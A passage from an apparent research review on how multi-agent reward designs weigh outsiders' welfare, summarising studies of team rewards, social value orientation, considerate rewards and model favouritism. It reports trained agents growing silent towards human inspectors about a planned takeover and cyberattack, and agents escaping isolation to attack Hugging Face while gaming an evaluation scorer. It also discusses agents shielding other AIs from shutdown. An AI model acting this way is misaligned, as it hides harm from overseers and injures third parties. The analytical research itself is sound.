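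Experiments on competition between teams of language models have the same limitation. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), Tonini and Galke had agents play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a tournament between groups. They tested three models separately, and with two of them, Qwen3 and Phi4, repeated play combined with competition between groups sustained cooperation. A rival group may therefore make language-model agents more cooperative, as theories of human conflict suggest, but the game gave the agents no way to attack a rival.

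*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) varies the weight on the team's reward. When the weight rose from 0 to 1, a model called Fable sought information 64 percentage points more often and protected its own reward 78 points less often. But it rarely passed the information on, and its team never succeeded. Like the studies of lazy agents, the paper examines work inside the team.

### A model trained on a collective reward

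Sarkar and colleagues trained crewmates on a shared reward, but their game always contained an opponent. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) address the question more directly in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation, in which one copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others as specialists. Training adds up all the copies' rewards and gives every copy's output the same credit. The tasks included software projects, mathematical proofs and financial simulations. The researchers then tested the model, at several stages of training, in games and scenarios it had not trained on.

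In one game, eight agents split into two teams received tokens. They could keep the tokens, spend them on their own team, spend them against the other team, or put them into a pool that benefited everybody. After 50 training steps, the agents spent 56% of their tokens against the other team. That share fell to about 2% after 150 steps and had risen to between 10% and 12% when training ended at 200 steps.

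Zarov and colleagues call this spending spiteful. Its fall is consistent with a team reward, which gives the agents no reason for spite. But the agents didn't become more generous to the other team. The share they kept rose from 20% to around half, and the pool for everybody never received more than 1%.

The agents also became more cautious with their own group in some games. In a stag hunt, the share that cooperated fell from 98% to 56%, and the agents increasingly cited the safety of the guaranteed payoff. In a game where they could contribute to a common fund, they gave 81% of their tokens after 100 steps and 31% after 150, before recovering to about half. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed above 90% throughout. The drop in spending against the other team may therefore be part of a general reluctance to spend tokens without a clear return.

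These results don't establish what the shared reward contributed. Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparable model as a single agent on the same tasks, so a long reinforcement learning run of any kind might have had the same effect. The reported comparisons also begin at step 50, so they don't show whether the first 50 steps raised or lowered the spending. To isolate the reward's effect, researchers would need to start from the same model, train one version on the collective reward and another on each agent's own reward, and test both before and after training.

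### Silence towards human overseers

In three further scenarios involving people outside the organisation, the agents almost always refused to do harm themselves. In one, none of 2,400 agents took control away from a human committee, though they could have. In another, at least 99% refused to sign a falsified safety report. In the third, none joined a cyberattack despite pressure from other agents.

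But in two scenarios, the agents became less likely to tell anyone. In the takeover scenario, every run at training step 50 included a report to an independent inspector, but from step 100 onwards at most 7% did. Reports of the planned cyberattack fell from 77% of runs to 3% or less after step 150. In the safety-report scenario, the share of agents that alerted the regulator fell from 68% to under 40%, recovered, and ended at 53%. The overall change was not statistically significant.

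Over the same training, the share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to about 60%. Helping a teammate could raise the organisation's reward, while reporting to an inspector earned the organisation nothing.

This is how an agent that gives no weight to outsiders should behave when staying silent doesn't harm its team. Zarov and colleagues suggest that the lack of any reward for reporting may be responsible, but say that their experiments don't isolate the cause. A single agent trained only to finish its task would have no more reason to report, so the decline doesn't point specifically to a shared reward.

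### The Hugging Face incident

Zarov and colleagues based their oversight scenarios on a real incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main goal was to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked.

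In METR's account, each agent had its own task to pass, though some risked failing theirs to gather information for the "collective". That describes how the evaluation scored the agents, not how OpenAI had rewarded the models in training. METR's investigation excluded earlier incidents in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR wants independent investigations to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged the misbehaviour. The attack therefore isn't evidence about shared rewards. Even with separate scores, the agents had a reason to work together against a third party, because they faced the same obstacle and a way past the scorer that worked for one could work for all.

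## Methods that count outsiders, and their costs

If an agent harms outsiders because their losses don't affect its reward, the direct remedy is to include those losses in the reward. The weight on them needn't be large. In the orchard, the team stops chasing the fifth agent away once that agent's apples count more than a quarter as much as a teammate's.

### Rewarding a balance between self and others

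Psychologists use the term social value orientation for the way a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a reward for learning agents. They compare an agent's reward with the mean reward of everyone else in its group and express the ratio as an angle:

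θ = arctan(mean reward of the others / own reward)

The angle is 0° when the agent gets everything, 45° when it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° when it gets nothing. Each agent has a target angle and learns from

U = own reward − w · |target − θ|,

where w determines how much it costs to miss the target. An agent that picks 3 apples while the others average 1 has an angle of 18°, so with a target of 45° it pays for a gap of 27°.

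McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. The agents played Cleanup and HarvestPatch. HarvestPatch is an orchard game in which a patch of trees dies permanently once agents take its last apple. In the table, an equality score of 1 means that all agents earn the same, and 0 means that one agent earns everything.

| Target angles in the population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
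|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The altruists produced far more than the selfish agents, but a few of them collected most of the reward. Every agent wanted the others to earn more, but some agents still had to collect the reward, so most worked for the group and a few specialised in eating. The mixed populations shared more evenly and did best in Cleanup. The 45° populations barely improved on selfish ones, perhaps partly because McKee and colleagues chose w by testing only altruists.

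A target ratio differs from a weight in a welfare sum. If an agent with a 45° target picks 1 apple while the others average 3, it again pays for a gap of 27°, and it can close that gap by making the others lose apples. The formula then gives the agent a reason to do harm that a selfish agent wouldn't have. (A 90° target doesn't have this problem, because the others can never have too much.)

Other rewards based on comparison carry the same risk. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents with inequity aversion, which penalises an agent for earning more or less than others. In Commons Harvest, another orchard game, an agent can fire a beam that takes 1 point from itself and 50 from its target. Seven inequity-averse agents that could see one another's rewards either almost stopped harvesting or fired at each other, and their collective return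 averaged −1,935.

Adding up rewards avoids this, but it protects only the total, so an agent included in the sum can still end up with nothing. When Mohamed and colleagues rewarded five Cleanup agents for the others' average outcome as well as their own, the group collected 1,530 apples per episode, the most of any method. The poorest agent got no apples, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. A version of inequity aversion that used estimated rewards divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally, but produced about 12% fewer apples.

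Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, try to prevent this by changing how agents learn. Each agent calculates one adjustment to its network that would raise its own return and another that would raise the average return. If the two conflict, it takes the adjustment for whichever return is lower and removes the part that would reduce the other. For example, if the agent's own return is lower, and the adjustments are (2, −1) for itself and (0, 1) for the group, it moves by (2, 0). Kim and Sycara prove that all agents' returns converge to the same level if such conflicts keep recurring and some other conditions hold, but the method doesn't protect an agent left out of the average.

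Agents that cooperate unconditionally can also be exploited, as the prosocial agents in Melting Pot were. If an agent gives its partner's reward the same weight as its own, cooperating with a defector still raises the weighted total, so training does not correct this. Baker's agents avoided the problem because their cooperation depended on what the partner did.

### Sharing no more than necessary

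Each agent added to the sum also adds random variation to the reward, which makes credit harder to assign. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of social dilemmas for learning agents, therefore looks for the smallest exchange of rewards in each game that achieves at least 95% of the best return.

Willis and colleagues calculate such minimums exactly for simple games. In one, three players stand in a ring, and a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the next player 3. Suppose each player keeps a share s of its reward and splits the rest equally between the other two. A player who cooperates then loses s and gets back 3(1 − s)/2, so the players cooperate as long as s is below 3/5. If each player instead gives everything it doesn't keep to the one player whose help it depends on, a player who cooperates gets back 3(1 − s), and s can be as high as 3/4. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov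 Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the idea to games that last many steps.

This suggests that an agent needs to count only the outsiders it can affect. But a weight set at the minimum leaves no margin for error. If the attack in the orchard earned each teammate 3 apples instead of 2, the weight needed to prevent it would rise from 0.25 to 0.58.

Reward transfer also requires a weak outsider to give up part of its reward for protection. To deter the attack, the fifth agent would have to sign over a quarter of its harvest to the team. The team would then lose 3 apples whenever the fifth agent lost 12, which cancels the gain from the attack. This arrangement resembles protection money, and a designer can avoid it by writing the weight into the team's reward, which takes nothing from the outsider. Willis and colleagues object that independent, self-interested agents may have no reason to adopt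 such a reward, whereas everybody who signs a transfer contract expects to gain. Their own method requires a currency that all parties value equally and a way to enforce the agreement.

### Estimating what others want

A person in the orchard sends out no reward signal, so the designer has to supply an estimate. In *Be Considerate* (2021), Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues use a list of value functions. Each one gives the return that somebody could expect from a certain state of the world onwards, and each has a probability. When the agent finishes its task in state s′, its last reward becomes

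α₁ · (own reward) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over the list, γ is the discount factor, and α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients" for the agent itself and for others. The agent doesn't need to know how many others there are or what they can do.

For agents that act at the same time, a related formula adds the others' estimated rewards at every step. Alamdari and colleagues tested it in a small world where two agents need the same key to enter a factory. When α₂, the weight on the second agent's reward, was 0, the first agent scored −24 and left with the key, so the second scored −123. Returning the key would have lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the second's by 90, so any α₂ above 1/90 was enough to make the first agent return it. When α₂ was above 1, the first agent let the second go first, which lowered its own score by another 8 points and raised the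 second's by 8, leaving the total unchanged.

Earlier methods for avoiding side effects, such as those of Krakovna and colleagues and of Turner and colleagues, penalise an agent for reducing what it could do later. This protects others only if they need the same things as the agent. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, imagine a robot cook that shares a kitchen with students, some of whom have severe allergies. Contaminating a pan doesn't limit what the robot can cook, so penalising the robot for losing its own abilities wouldn't prevent the contamination.

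A considerate reward depends on accurate estimates of what other agents need. In the key game with α₂ = 0.05, returning the key is worthwhile only if the agent's list gives at least a 22% chance that the other agent needs it, since 0.05 × 90 × 0.22 is about 1. If the list gives a 10% chance, the agent leaves with the key, just as it would if it put no weight on others. Alamdari and colleagues also propose using the worst value function on the list instead of the average. The agent would then return the key here, but its choice would depend on the most pessimistic entry on the list, however unlikely that entry is.

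An agent that tries to help others can also harm them if it wrongly estimates what they find rewarding. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, recorded simulated chefs working in pairs, estimated what each chef found rewarding, and then replaced one chef with an AI partner that gave an adjustable weight to the other chef's estimated reward. When the estimates came from MAMQL, an existing method, raising that weight didn't improve the other chef's results and sometimes made them worse.

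Alamdari and colleagues suggest that designers could learn people's value functions from observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but they didn't try to build a realistic list. Mohamed and colleagues offer a partial substitute. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses what it learned to estimate other agents' rewards from what they see and do. In Escape Room, some agents have to pull a lever, losing 1 point each, so that others can leave and gain 10. Selfish agents never pulled it, but the best of the agents that used estimated rewards reached the highest possible return. In Commons Harvest, agents using the method achieved twice the collective return of selfish agents, though agents that saw the true rewards did better still.

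When two of the five Cleanup agents valued apples twice as much as the rest, the agents still cooperated. But the group did not give more apples to those two, even when agents could see the true rewards. The method also needs access to the other agents' observations during training, and it can't assign a value to events that never affect the agent's own reward. For example, an agent rewarded only for apples can't estimate what an allergic reaction is like for a student.

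One of Alamdari and colleagues' formulas compares each person's prospects at the end with their prospects at the start and counts only losses. This might also limit exploitation, because the agent gains nothing by doing favours for a defector but still counts the 12 apples that the fifth agent would lose in an attack. However, the formula also penalises the agent for punishing a cheat. It doesn't rule out all harm either, since an agent could damage somebody's prospects and then repair them just enough to avoid the penalty.

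All of these formulas have two problems. First, people's rewards may be on very different scales, and Alamdari and colleagues have no general way to make them comparable. Second, an agent that expects a penalty at the end of its task may put off finishing. The researchers prove that the agent will finish if every step lowers its total reward, later rewards aren't discounted, and finishing is always possible.

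### Changing the teams during training

An agent that has learned to attack anything red needs a different remedy. If red agents are teammates in some training episodes and opponents in others, colour does not predict whether an agent is an opponent, so training should not teach the agent to attack based on colour.

Shuffling the teams could do more than this if agents can't tell who is on their team. In the orchard, an attack changes the attacker's reward by +3 if the fifth agent is outside the sum and by −9 if it is inside with full weight. If the fifth agent is inside with probability p, the average change is 3 − 12p, so attacking lowers the attacker's reward on average once p exceeds 0.25. Hidden membership with probability p gives the same incentive as an open weight of p. It also adds the same kind of noise to the reward. If agents can see who is on the team, they can choose to attack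 only when the fifth agent is outside, so shuffling no longer protects it.

The idea that shuffled teams are less hostile to harmless strangers than fixed teams remains a conjecture, and researchers have tested only parts of it. McKee and colleagues drew a new group for every episode, but each agent's reward depended on everyone in its group, so there were no outsiders. Some of their altruists kept the same role whoever they were with, so changing partners alone did not produce flexible behaviour. Baker's random groups included outsiders, but in Oasis two of his agents still shut out the third.

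If no human ever belongs to a team in training, looking or moving like a human reliably marks an outsider, however thoroughly designers shuffle the agents among teams. To remove this cue, designers would need to include simulated people and count their welfare in some episodes.

### Working out whom an agent counts

Designers may also want to check what weights an agent has ended up with. Villin and Dimitrakakis try to recover them from behaviour. In their model, agent i in a group of n maximises

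R(i) = r(i) + λ(i)/(n − 1) · Σ r(k),

where r(i) is what the agent finds rewarding for its own sake and the sum runs over the other members. A selfish agent has λ = 0, an altruist has a positive λ, and an agent that gains from others' losses has a negative one.

Different combinations of r and λ can explain the same behaviour. An agent that cleans the river may care how many apples the pickers get, or it may like cleaning. A chef who stands in front of the pot may want to cook or want a colleague to fail. Even if λ is known, many versions of r fit the observed behaviour.

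Watching the agent with other partners helps show why it cleans. If it keeps cleaning among agents that never pick apples, concern for pickers can't be the reason. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that λ can be recovered exactly, and r up to a constant, if each agent appears in two groups that behave differently enough. One additional agent makes this possible, since four agents can form several groups of three. The proof assumes that each agent responds almost optimally to the others and that the agents know one another's rewards.

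In random three-player games, the most accurate of their methods estimated λ with an error of 0.024 using data from more than one group, and 0.352 using the same amount of data from a single group. Random guessing scores 1 on this scale. In the kitchen, the errors were 0.008 and 0.076. The advantage of using more than one group depends on the method, though. In the three-player games, another method did nearly as well with one group (an error of 0.059) as with more than one (0.040).

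This method measures how altruistic an agent is in general, not whose welfare it counts, because the model gives each agent a single λ for all partners. That doesn't fit a team-rewarded agent. Researchers could apply the method separately with only teammates as partners and with only outsiders. In groups of three, a full team reward should give λ = 2 with two teammates and λ = 0 with two outsiders. A negative λ with outsiders would be a warning sign, but it could reflect either a negative weight on their welfare or a habit. The largest test world had only 3,420 states, so the method is also a long way from working on large neural networks.

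With language models, it is easier to change the recipient and see whether the behaviour changes. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, put five models in seven situations where they could help or comfort another model. In one, a model with a deadline could give up places in a queue for computing time to another model that was stuck. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated recipients from their own family better, while Grok 4.3 treated its own family worse. A model's average treatment of its own family and of others differed by up to 13 percentage points.

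Asking the models would have been less informative. When the recipient was another Claude, Claude didn't mention the recipient's identity in most cases. It acknowledged being influenced by it in 10% of cases and denied it in 3%. Cassel and colleagues note that they measured only apparent concern, since a model may help for reasons unrelated to the recipient's welfare. They also don't know what causes the favouritism, so it isn't evidence about team rewards.

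### Who decides who counts

All of these methods require someone to decide whose welfare counts and how much. In an example by Alamdari and colleagues, an agent and a second traveller, Bob, want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses Alice's garden. Alice loses 20 points whenever somebody walks on her flowers. If the agent gives Alice's welfare a weight of 0, it walks through the garden. With a weight of 1, it goes around. With a weight of 10, it also builds a fence, which loses it 50 points, because it now counts Bob stepping on the flowers as a loss of 200. The fence protects Alice's flowers but forces Bob to take the longer path.

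In their later paper, Alamdari and colleagues suggest giving more weight to whoever is worst off, or letting the members of a group vote on what the agent should value on the group's behalf. A vote can settle disagreements within a group, but somebody still has to choose the groups, decide who belongs to them and set their weights. These weights can be negative, so whoever controls them can also use them to harm people.

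Leaving the decision to contracts, as Willis and colleagues propose, favours those who can sign them. A passer-by may never learn that a contract exists, and someone with no reward to transfer has nothing to offer the other parties.

Whether to count other AI agents is a harder question, because counting them may conflict with human oversight. Cassel and colleagues note that AI welfare researchers list surveillance, modification and shutdown as possible harms to AI systems, and overseers rely on all three. An agent that counted these as losses could have a reason to shield other agents from their human supervisors, though nobody has shown that such concern leads current models to collude. A designer who adds other AI agents to the welfare sum therefore has to decide whether shutting one down counts as harm.
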